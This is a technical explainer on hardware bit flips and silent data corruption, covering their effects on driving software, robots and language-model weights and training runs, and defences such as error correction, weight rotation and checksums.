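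Several things protect the car from a brief error. Production systems recalculate everything 60 to 100 times a second, so a fresh value soon replaces a wrong one. The software combines several sensors and tracks objects over time, so one bad image doesn't make it lose track of a pedestrian. The controller also smooths sudden changes in the commands.

The car's inertia also limits the effect of a brief error. If a wrong command makes a car accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for one step of a simulation that updates 7.5 times a second, the car gains about 1 mph and moves 3 centimetres further than it should. The software then detects the extra speed and brakes. In one test, NVIDIA's software recovered this way from 30 consecutive wrong throttle values. In another, Apollo received 30 wrong values when it had too little time left to stop, and it ended up in an unsafe state.

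An error in the last stages of the software passes through fewer of these protections. In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) injected bit flips into Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often the flips changed its final output. Flips in three programs near the end of the chain changed the output 20%, 71% and 80% of the time, all higher rates than for the programs that process sensor data. These three programs each ran in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so running them twice and comparing the results would add little computing time.

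Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on the kind of small computer a vehicle might carry, connected to a simulator. Again, flips in the control stage did the most harm and flips in perception the least. The manoeuvre also mattered. When 10% of camera images failed to arrive in time, the car completed 94% of runs in which it followed another vehicle, but only 55% of those in which it overtook one.

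### Errors that stay

This recalculation does not help if every new calculation uses the same wrong number. If the car in the earlier example accelerates for five seconds instead of one step, it gains 37.5 metres on the car ahead, three-quarters of the gap at the start of the OpenPilot runs. A flipped weight can cause an error that lasts this long because the software never recalculates its weights.

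Hardware can also get stuck repeating a wrong output. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes tests of an image classifier in a proton beam. In one test, the classifier labelled 61 images as expected, then labelled the next 39 "bird", although the set contained no birds. The system's logs and health checks showed nothing wrong. A filter that compares each result with the previous ones would soon stop catching the error, because the wrong results agree with each other.

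OpenPilot can also protect against errors by returning control to the driver. In each of 1,000 trials, Schmedding and colleagues flipped two random bits in one weight. The software handed over control in 21% of trials, usually because it could not find a workable path. Hazards occurred in 2.6% and an accident in 0.1%. When the researchers targeted the 50 most important weights, the software handed over control slightly less often and hazards rose to about 23%, but accidents remained below 1%. In a similar test of Learning by Cheating, a research system with no driver and no such checks, 5.9% of random flips ended in an accident.

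A handover only helps if the driver has time to act. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, faults that steered the car right took it out of its lane in every run, after 1.3 seconds on average, and accidents followed at 2.9 seconds. According to figures that Jha and colleagues used for Kayotee, an alert driver needs about 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to respond. That would leave the driver less than half a second to correct the steering before an accident.

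### Drones and robots

Wan and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated drones. Bit flips in the stages that map the surroundings and check for collisions caused at most 3.6% of missions to fail. The average failure rate for bit flips in the planning and control stages was more than twice as high as in the earlier stages.

Robots that run on large neural networks also tolerate random bit flips far better than chosen ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In simulation, one model completed 88% of its tasks normally and 80% after 300 random flips, but none after three chosen ones. On a real robot arm, a different type of model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts without flips, 16 of 20 with random flips, and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips. The difference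 between 14 and 16 could easily be due to chance. The researchers made the flips in software, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could flip those exact bits in a robot's memory.

An earlier stage can be more fragile than the last one. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) injected errors into agents that carry out tasks, mainly in the game Minecraft. A language model plans the task, and a smaller network chooses each action. Both still worked when up to about one bit in 10 million was wrong, but at higher error rates the action network held up much better than the planner. Xie and colleagues attribute the planner's weakness to a few unusually large values inside the language model. The action network may also hold up better because a task involves hundreds or thousands of actions, and one bad action need not ruin it.

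### From simulated crashes to real ones

Simulated faults can be milder or harsher than real ones. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos and Kritikakou, 2022) compared software injection with tests in a neutron beam. An object detector made 8.66 times as many detection errors in the beam as predicted from single-bit injection, and the researchers could match the beam results only by injecting more complicated errors. By contrast, Jha and colleagues' simulated faults can be harsher than real ones because they injected bit flips directly into values that the program had just computed, which leaves out the many real flips that hit unused circuits.

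The OpenPilot tests have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because standard error-correcting memory can't repair them. But that holds only if both bits are in the same word, and the researchers don't mention requiring this in their search. Even if both bits were in the same word, the memory would report the error, and the car could reload the weights or alert the driver.

A search for the worst faults also can't give a crash rate. The search covered 16 bits in each of 100 weights. If Supercombo was the same size as in the 2024 study, about one random flip in 116,000 would land on one of those bits. The search results are more relevant to deliberate attacks, where somebody picks the bits. The random trials by Schmedding and colleagues are a better guide to accidental flips, but only one of the 1,000 trials produced an accident, so the true share could be anywhere from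 about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Estimating a crash rate would also require knowing how often such flips occur in real cars, which neither OpenPilot study measured.

No road crash appears to have been publicly traced to a bit flip in self-driving software. Schmedding and colleagues write that such faults "have already contributed to vehicle crashes", but their only source is a 2013 press article about the Toyota throttle case, in which nobody showed that a bit had flipped. Zhao and colleagues make a similar claim and cite the same article, along with two papers on deliberate bit-flip attacks. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported on a couple whose 2008 Toyota RAV4 suddenly accelerated and hit a wall. Some experts suspected cosmic rays, but the couple did not know the cause. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that there have been none, because restarting a car can erase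 a flipped bit before anyone looks for it.

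## Bit errors in the weights of neural networks

A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, and flipping a bit in one of them usually has no visible effect. But in one experiment, a single flipped bit made a model with 7 billion weights useless at predicting text. The outcome depends on the bit's position within the weight and on the values the network multiplies by that weight.

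### What each bit of a weight is worth

Many networks store their weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. If the exponent bits represent the whole number *E* and the fraction bits represent *F*, the stored value is

± 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + *F*/128).

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so *E* is 126 and *F* is 0. Flipping different bits of this number gives very different results.

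| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | 2⁻⁶⁵, almost zero |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.5039 |

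The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, so even a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

Experiments show the same differences between bits. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, a 2026 study of faults in graphics-processor instructions, describes flips in the low-order bits as almost harmless and the highest bits as the most sensitive. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect during training.

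FP16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits. Flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is far too large for a weight but tiny compared with 10³⁸.

### Why 8-bit weights limit the damage

To save memory, engineers often convert weights to 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127. Each group of weights shares a scale, and the network multiplies each whole number by its group's scale to recover the weight. With a scale of 0.004, the number 125 represents a weight of 0.5. In binary, 125 is 01111101. Flipping the top bit gives 11111101, which represents −3 in the usual encoding of negative numbers, so the weight becomes −0.012.

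A single flip can change the stored number by at most 128 steps. Engineers normally choose the scale so that the largest weight in the group is 127 steps from zero, so the error is never much bigger than that weight. This limit does not apply to the scale itself, which is usually a floating-point number. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) points out that a flip in the scale can change every weight in the group at once.

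### How one huge value spreads

A layer of a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. If one weight becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸ and its input is 0.1, their product is 1.7 × 10³⁷, and the other products no longer affect the sum. The next layer uses that sum in all of its outputs, so they become huge too. Once a value exceeds the format's maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the hardware records it as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and nearly every calculation that includes a NaN also gives NaN.

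Most language models normalise the values between layers, often by dividing them all by their root mean square, a kind of average size. This limits a huge value but can erase the others. Suppose a layer produces 4,096 values, all equal to 1 except a corrupted one of 10,000. The root mean square is about 156, so the corrupted value shrinks to 64 and the others to 0.0064. The next layer receives numbers of a manageable size but almost none of the original information. If the corrupted value is 10³⁷, its square overflows to infinity, and dividing by infinity turns every value into zero.

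Range clipping works better here because it changes only the bad value. If values in normal use never exceed 20, the program can replace a corrupted value of 10,000 with 20 before normalising, which keeps the other results close to what they would have been without the error. The program needs a separate test for NaN because an ordinary comparison can miss it. Clipping also can't correct an error that stays within the normal range.

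Smaller errors often fade on their way through the network. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected errors into the intermediate results of three language models. Each model has about 30 blocks, which are groups of layers that process the text in turn. Errors in the last three or four blocks did the most harm, because few calculations remained to dampen them. Within a block, the most vulnerable layer was the "down projection", which condenses a long list of values into a shorter one and so concentrates the error.

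### Many random flips do little harm

Huang and colleagues also flipped random bits in FP16 weights, one per run, and tested the models on 13 kinds of task. Accuracy averaged over the three models fell by at most about 2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on writing code. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5% accuracy across all tasks without a fault, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two in the same weight.

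A network adds up thousands of products at a time, so one slightly wrong product rarely changes the answer. A mixture-of-experts model also leaves many weights unused at any given time, because it divides part of its network into "experts" and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Huang and colleagues found that one such model, with 41.9 billion weights, lost less accuracy from weight errors than a smaller model that used all its weights. The small component that selects the experts was much more sensitive to errors, but it held less than 0.1% of the weights.

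A fall of 2 points in these averages could mean that every flip does a little harm, or that one flip in forty ruins a model and the rest do nothing. Huang and colleagues flipped each bit position separately in Phi's intermediate results. Accuracy on one set of yes/no questions fell to 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit, but was at least 80.5% for every other position.

### When random flips ruin a model

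Liu and Chen looked at individual trials instead of averages. They measured damage by perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts a text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/25 has a perplexity of 25, as if it were picking at random from 25 tokens.

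The researchers tested OPT-125M, a small language model with a normal perplexity of about 25. In each of 500 trials, they gave every bit of the 8-bit weights in the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. This flipped roughly 200,000 bits per trial. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, the researchers' threshold for a catastrophic failure. In the worst trial, it reached 6,442.

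They then replayed the flips from representative failures in smaller and smaller groups until they found single bits that could cause a catastrophe alone. Flipping the top bit of one weight in OPT-125M raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. Liu and Chen found similar bits in two larger models, where one flip raised perplexity from 5 to about 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6 to about 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

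All of these were 8-bit weights, so the flips changed each weight by a limited amount. The damage was severe because those weights multiplied unusually large inputs. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, most inputs were between −0.2 and 0.2, but one regularly reached about 6. An error in a weight that multiplies this input has at least 30 times the effect of the same error in most of the layer's other weights. The critical weights in the two larger models also multiplied the most extreme input in their layers.

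### How rare the critical bits are

A network can tolerate many random bit flips even if flipping certain single bits would ruin it, because those critical bits are rare. If each failure of OPT-125M came from one critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% would imply about 180 such bits. The linear layers hold roughly 680 million bits, so a random flip would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting a critical one.

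Liu and Chen also ran 1,000 trials at the same error rate on each of four newer models. Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and the other three in 0.1% or 0.2%. By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B has about 115 critical bits among 52 billion, or one in 450 million. These are rough estimates, because several less harmful flips could also combine to cause a failure.

The tests used far more errors than a working computer would normally accumulate. Each trial on Qwen2.5-7B involved about 15.7 million flips. Unprotected memory would take more than 25 years to accumulate that many, even at the ten upsets per gigabyte-hour given earlier for one type of memory at cruising altitude.

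The estimates also apply only to 8-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of any BF16 weight can make the weight enormous, so the share of dangerous bits is probably much higher in BF16. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from flips in 8-bit integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16, but they tested errors in intermediate results rather than in stored weights.

### Super weights

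In 2024, researchers led by Mengxia Yu found that removing a single weight could ruin a large language model. They called such weights "super weights". They removed a weight by setting it to zero, so the finding shows how much a model can depend on one weight, but not how a bit flip in that weight would affect the model.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions Yu's team published. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B, it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A badly damaged model can still often pick the best of four answers, so multiple-choice tests can understate the damage.

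The researchers then set the largest weights in five other models to zero, with no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or their super weights may not be the largest weights. In the smaller model OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in intermediate values for all 1,000 sample texts. This fits Liu and Chen's explanation that a weight's importance depends on its input as well as its size.

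### Are larger models safer?

The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion weights. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 5,000 bit flips, this model still had an accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 4.8% for a model with 1.5 billion weights. But the larger model has about 47 times as many weights, so the same number of flips affected a much smaller share of them.

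Liu and Chen kept the error rate constant rather than the number of errors, and larger models had no clear advantage. Qwen2.5-7B failed 17 times as often as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has less than a tenth as many weights. A larger model may therefore withstand a fixed number of errors better than a smaller one and still have critical bits.

No published test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Their developers mostly keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't inject errors into them.

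### Repairing a weight or setting it to zero

When error-correcting memory finds two flipped bits in a word, it can't repair them. The computer can reload the model, but that takes time. In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) tested setting the damaged weight to zero, which is faster. Most weights are small, so zero is usually closer to the right value than a number with a wrong high-order bit.

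In one experiment, a network with about 81,000 weights normally recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. When each bit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, accuracy without protection fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing. Error correction alone raised it to 66.5%. At that rate of bit flips, only about ten weights would have had two or more flips, and these accounted for the remaining loss. Setting uncorrectable weights to zero as well brought accuracy back to 98.9%. Error correction added 47% to the circuit area, and zeroing weights added only another half a percentage point.

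At ten times that error rate, many weights had three or more flips, which the code can't reliably detect, and accuracy fell to 14%. Zeroing is also dangerous for the few weights that matter most, since setting a super weight to zero ruined the models in the tests by Subramanian and colleagues. Another problem is that standard server memory holds four BF16 weights in each 64-bit word and can't identify which of the four is wrong.

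Zeroing large groups of weights can be worse than leaving the errors alone. RADAR, an earlier defence, zeroes a whole group of 512 weights when the group fails a check. In Liu and Chen's random trials on four models, RADAR failed every time. At their error rate, about 70% of the groups would have contained at least one bit flip.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra memory by storing the check bits inside the model. The check bits protect the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers and replace low-order bits in other layers, where small changes do little harm. In tests on language models with up to 13 billion weights, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of normal even when 12% of bits flipped. But the researchers assumed that the errors missed the layers holding the check bits, and a real memory fault could hit those layers as well as the protected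 ones.

### Rotating the weights

Liu and Chen's own defence spreads extreme inputs over many channels, the separate positions in a layer's list of inputs. This reduces the harm that any one wrong weight can do, but it does not repair the weight.

If a layer has two inputs, 6 and 0, multiplying them by a suitable rotation matrix *Q* turns them into 4.24 and 4.24. The layer's output stays the same if engineers apply the reverse rotation to the weights in advance. A layer with inputs *X* and weights *W* computes *XW*, which equals (*XQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix. When an input of 6 is spread evenly over 512 channels, each channel carries about 0.27, so an error in any one weight does about 23 times less damage than it would have done at the original input.

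With this protection, none of the four models failed in any of its 1,000 random trials, so the true failure rate for each is probably below 0.3%. The rotation slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and token generation by up to 10%. An existing rotation method, designed to help compress models, also prevented every failure in these trials, but it slowed prompt processing more. Neither method protects the scales, and Liu and Chen's method also leaves the normalisation settings exposed.

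### Finding the damaged block

The only sign that a model is damaged may be that its answers have become worse. If a clean copy is available, software can run both models on the same text and find the first block where their intermediate values differ. It can then compare the weights in that block and replace the damaged ones. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) restored full accuracy this way in every test.

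When no clean copy is available, their software looks for a block that behaves abnormally. Each block adds its result to a running list of values, so the software can slightly strengthen or weaken a block's contribution and measure how the model's errors change. Strengthening a damaged block makes the errors much worse, and weakening it reduces the errors. Changing a healthy block has much less effect. Testing 32 blocks at eight strengths takes 256 runs over a set of sample questions, though the researchers think two strengths would be enough.

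The software then switches off the damaged block. In one test, a single flip in a carefully chosen bit cut the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights from 61% to 3.2%, and switching off the block raised it to 51%. The researchers tested flips that did severe damage, and a milder error might not stand out from the normal differences between blocks.

### Checking the multiplication

A checksum can detect a wrong weight while the network is using it. Suppose a layer multiplies one input by the weights 2 and 3, and the program has already stored their sum, 5. For an input of 4, the outputs are 8 and 12, which add up to 20, the same as the input times the stored sum. If a bit flip changes the 3 to a 7, the outputs add up to 36 instead of 20, and the program detects the error. As with any checksum, the program must calculate the stored sum before the flip occurs.

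Floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so the two totals can differ slightly even without an error. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, developed a method to calculate how much difference to allow. It caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of BF16 matrices and raised no false alarms, but reduced speed by an average of 12%. It can miss flips in the low fraction bits, though those are usually harmless.

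Repeating a calculation can catch a brief error, but it can't catch a wrong weight, because both runs use the same weight. Huang and colleagues had a model generate its first token twice and compared the results. This caught 82% of harmful errors in the calculation and made the first token take 3.4% longer.

### Comparing the defences

The researchers used different models and error rates, so the results in this table don't rank the methods.

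| Defence | Result | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction plus zeroing (Raji and colleagues) | 98.9% accuracy, against 66.5% with correction alone | 47.5% more circuit area | Removes important weights too |
| Hidden check bits (Rahaman and colleagues) | About one point of accuracy lost with 12% of bits flipped | No extra memory, 0.41% more chip area | Assumes the check bits stay intact |
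| Rotation (Liu and Chen) | No failures in 1,000 trials on each of four models | 5–14% slower on prompts | Covers only the linear layers |
| Switching off a damaged block (Karamat and colleagues) | Accuracy back from 3.2% to 51%, against 61% normally | Up to 256 test runs | Loses the block's normal function |
| Checksums on multiplication (Gao, Hua and Chen) | Every flip in the top five exponent bits detected | 12% slower | Can miss small errors |
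| Range clipping | Huge values limited before they spread | One comparison per value, plus data to set the range | Leaves the wrong weight in memory |

Ordinary error-correcting memory and a clean copy of the weights are a sensible first defense against accidental errors, because together they can restore the exact values. Rotation and clipping are more useful as a second defense that limits the damage until someone notices the error.

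### Deliberate flips

Attackers can target the bits that random errors almost never hit. Liu and Chen searched for the most damaging flips and found that 2 to 18 were enough to raise the perplexity of each of eight unprotected models above 100. With their rotation, every model withstood at least 78 flips.

An attacker also needs a way to change the memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one user of a shared graphics processor could flip bits in another user's data. The attack was tested on five image-recognition models on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. Flipping a single bit in each model reduced its accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

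NVIDIA recommended turning on the card's error-correcting memory, which could repair all the flips seen in that study. Error correction slows the A6000 by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of its memory. But in 2026, the Toronto group developed a stronger attack, GPUThor, that can overwhelm this protection on several workstation cards. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA published updated guidance in August.

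Error correction still reduces the number of successful flips, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, but some attacks flip three bits in the same word, which the memory can miscorrect without reporting a problem. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* warns that this could leave a model with a wrong weight that nobody would find. The researchers found no flips in two other types of graphics memory, HBM and GDDR7. On vulnerable cards, operators can avoid sharing a processor with users they don't trust and regularly check the weights in memory against a checksum of the original file.

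## Silent errors in the computers that train AI models

Some processors have a defect that makes them calculate wrongly without reporting an error. These processors are rare, but training a large AI model can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so a training run is likely to include a few defective ones. Engineers at Meta and Google have found silent errors in their training runs, and researchers have measured how the errors change a model's weights. Nobody has publicly traced the behaviour of a model in use to one of these errors.

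### The core that computed zero

A modern processor contains many cores, each of which can run its own program. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault in a single core at Facebook, now Meta. The company stored compressed files and unpacked them on request. Before unpacking a file, the software calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. The faulty core sometimes returned zero for files that were not empty, so the software never wrote them to the output database, and the application that needed them failed.

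The machine's logs showed no errors, and the job ran on many machines at once, so the fault seemed to come and go. Engineers eventually traced it to core 59 of one processor. Whenever that core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, it got 0 instead of 156, although it correctly got 142 for 1.1⁵². Some of its other wrong answers were more believable, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers cut 430,000 lines of low-level code to 60 that still reproduced the error.

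Error-correcting memory (ECC) can't catch a processor's calculation errors. If a core multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory calculates valid check bits for the 5, and every later read passes the check.

### How many faulty chips to expect

Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, or very roughly one per thousand machines. *Cores that don't count*, a 2021 paper from Google, called such cores "mercurial" and estimated that there were a few per several thousand machines, about the same rate.

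The expected number of faulty chips in a job is the number of chips multiplied by the share that are faulty. In the table, the assumed share is one in 1,000.

| Chips in the job | Expected number of faulty chips | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 16,000 | 16 | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 100 | Over 99.99% |

The real number of faulty chips in a training run may be quite different. The estimates from Meta and Google are for general-purpose processors, while AI training mostly uses graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators. Operators also test their machines and remove the ones that fail. But even if testing removed 99% of the faulty chips, a job with 100,000 chips would still have one faulty chip on average. Chips can also develop faults after they pass the tests.

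### Silent errors in real training runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, but Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected its Gemini training every week or two, which would be four to eight times in 54 days.

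*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 678 unexpected interruptions, 37 of which (5.5%) came from silent corruption or other numerical problems. The Llama 3 share was 1.4%, but the newer category is broader, so the difference doesn't show that silent corruption has become more common.

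Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, the job used about 4,000 servers at a time, and roughly one in 600 was faulty. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

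These counts include only the errors that somebody noticed.

### What a wrong number does during training

A language model learns in steps. In the forward pass of each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model and calculate the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text. In the backward pass, they calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

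*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, a 2026 fault-injection study, flipped chosen bits in matrix multiplications while small language models trained on one GPU. Errors in the forward pass sometimes made the loss jump, but it returned to normal at once. Lasting damage came almost entirely from errors in the backward pass. The size of the gradient, normally about 2, reached 10¹⁹ or infinity in some runs.

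Training programs usually shrink a gradient that is too large by scaling down all its entries. If one wrong entry is enormous, this scaling shrinks the correct entries almost to zero, as normalisation between layers does, so the model learns almost nothing from that batch of text.

Many of the injected errors had no measurable effect on the final loss, but in every run where the researchers compared the weights, the final weights differed from those of the same run without errors. The researchers injected errors far more often than they occur in real training, so the results don't show how often this damage happens in real runs.

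### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied real faults instead of injected ones. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using the same data and order of operations. Healthy machines gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference had to come from the faulty machine.

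The researchers first compared the outputs of individual parts of the model, replacing each wrong value with the correct one so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, but ten of the twelve never averaged more than one wrong value in 5,000. The errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

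Next, the researchers compared the gradients, restoring the correct weights after every step. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while they trained a model with about 8 billion weights for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift too. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers concluded that an error mainly triggers the drift, and that training then amplifies the small difference.

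The results were less reassuring for fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further for a particular task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, the model trained on the healthy machine was 90.8% accurate. The loss spiked on some faulty machines, and training usually recovered. But on one of them, a spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%.

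Each model in this study trained entirely on one faulty machine. Large training runs average the gradients from many machines, which dilutes a small error. If one machine in 1,000 has a 5% error, the error in the average is about 0.005%. Averaging helps much less with an enormous value, because 10¹⁹ divided by 1,000 is still 10¹⁶.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The checksum that detects a wrong weight in a layer also works for whole matrices, and a second checksum can locate the error. Suppose matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

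To check it, the program adds up each row of *B*, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies *A* by these two sums:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

These must equal the row sums of the product. If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the first row no longer matches.

| Row | Correct product | Product with a fault | Expected sum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, 22 | 19, 30 | 41 | 49 |
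| 2 | 43, 50 | 43, 50 | 93 | 93 |

The difference of 8 is the size of the error. To find which column the error is in, the program uses a second checksum that counts the first column once and the second column twice. Calculated from the inputs, this checksum should be 63 for the first row, but the faulty row gives 19 + 2 × 30 = 79. This difference is 16, and 16 divided by 8 is 2, so the error is in column 2. The program subtracts 8 from the 30 and recovers 22. The method works if each row has at most one error.

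In principle, the check requires little extra computation. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications with the standard method, and the basic check adds only *n*². Gao and colleagues' V-ABFT method slowed multiplication by 12%, while they put the overhead of duplicating the calculation at more than 200%.

### How large a difference is an error?

Floating-point rounding can make the two sums differ even when nothing is wrong. In BF16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258, so adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

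The program therefore needs a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms from rounding but low enough to catch real errors. One approach is to assume that all rounding errors are as large as possible and in the same direction. According to Gao and colleagues, this can give thresholds 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the actual rounding differences.

V-ABFT, published in February 2026, assumes instead that many rounding errors partly cancel out. For each row of *A*, it calculates a threshold from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that row, and the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each row *k* of *B*. If *B* has *N* columns, the threshold is

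*T* = *e* × [*N*|μ| Σ|μₖ| + 2.5 √(*N*μ² Σσₖ² + *N*²σ² Σμₖ²) + 2.5 √*N* σ √(Σσₖ²)],

where each sum runs over all the rows of *B*. The first term allows for rounding errors that add up in one direction, and the other two allow for random ones. The factor *e* depends on the hardware. Engineers measure it once by running many fault-free multiplications, finding the largest relative difference and adding a 20% margin.

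To save time, V-ABFT estimates the standard deviations using an upper limit on the variance, σ², which can never exceed (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, this limit is 3 × 2 = 6, while the true variance is 3.5. Using the limit makes the threshold somewhat higher than necessary, so false alarms are less likely.

In tests with BF16 matrices, V-ABFT's thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding differences, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. V-ABFT became less sensitive as the matrices grew. For one type of data, it caught 73% of flips in the third-lowest exponent bit in small matrices and none in matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Checking the result before the hardware rounds it to 16 bits would allow thresholds about 1,000 times finer, but engineers would have to modify the multiplication program.

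Checksums did poorly on the real faulty machines. When Ma and colleagues added them to the model's linear layers, only one machine triggered frequent alarms. The errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold, or they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also slowed the machines, which may have made the faults rarer. It is unclear how well V-ABFT would detect faults in real defective chips, because Ma and colleagues used an older, looser threshold, and Gao and colleagues tested V-ABFT on injected bit flips.

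### Repeating the work

Repeating a calculation can catch errors in any part of it, including the parts that matrix checksums don't cover. But the second run should use a different chip, because a core like core 59 will give the same wrong answer again. Both runs must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same output. Meta's engineers run the same short training job on many servers, compare the resulting weights, and investigate any server whose weights differ from the rest. They had to turn off some speed optimisations to make the job deterministic.

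Such a test can miss a fault that appears only under heavy load. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a faulty machine made errors at every step. It made very few when the researchers checked its intermediate results more closely, which reduced the load.

Ma and colleagues suggest checking for silent errors during training. In a large run, many groups of machines, called replicas, each hold a copy of the model and process different text. An extra replica could repeat the work of one of the others at each step and compare gradients. With 100 replicas, this would need only about 1% more hardware, but it would check each replica once every 100 steps. If a faulty replica made an error once every 1,000 steps, the check would take 100,000 steps on average to catch one, or about 23 days at 20 seconds a step.

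Comparing the replicas' weights after each step takes less computation, but it misses errors in the gradient. The replicas combine their gradients before updating, so they all apply the same wrong update and their weights still match.

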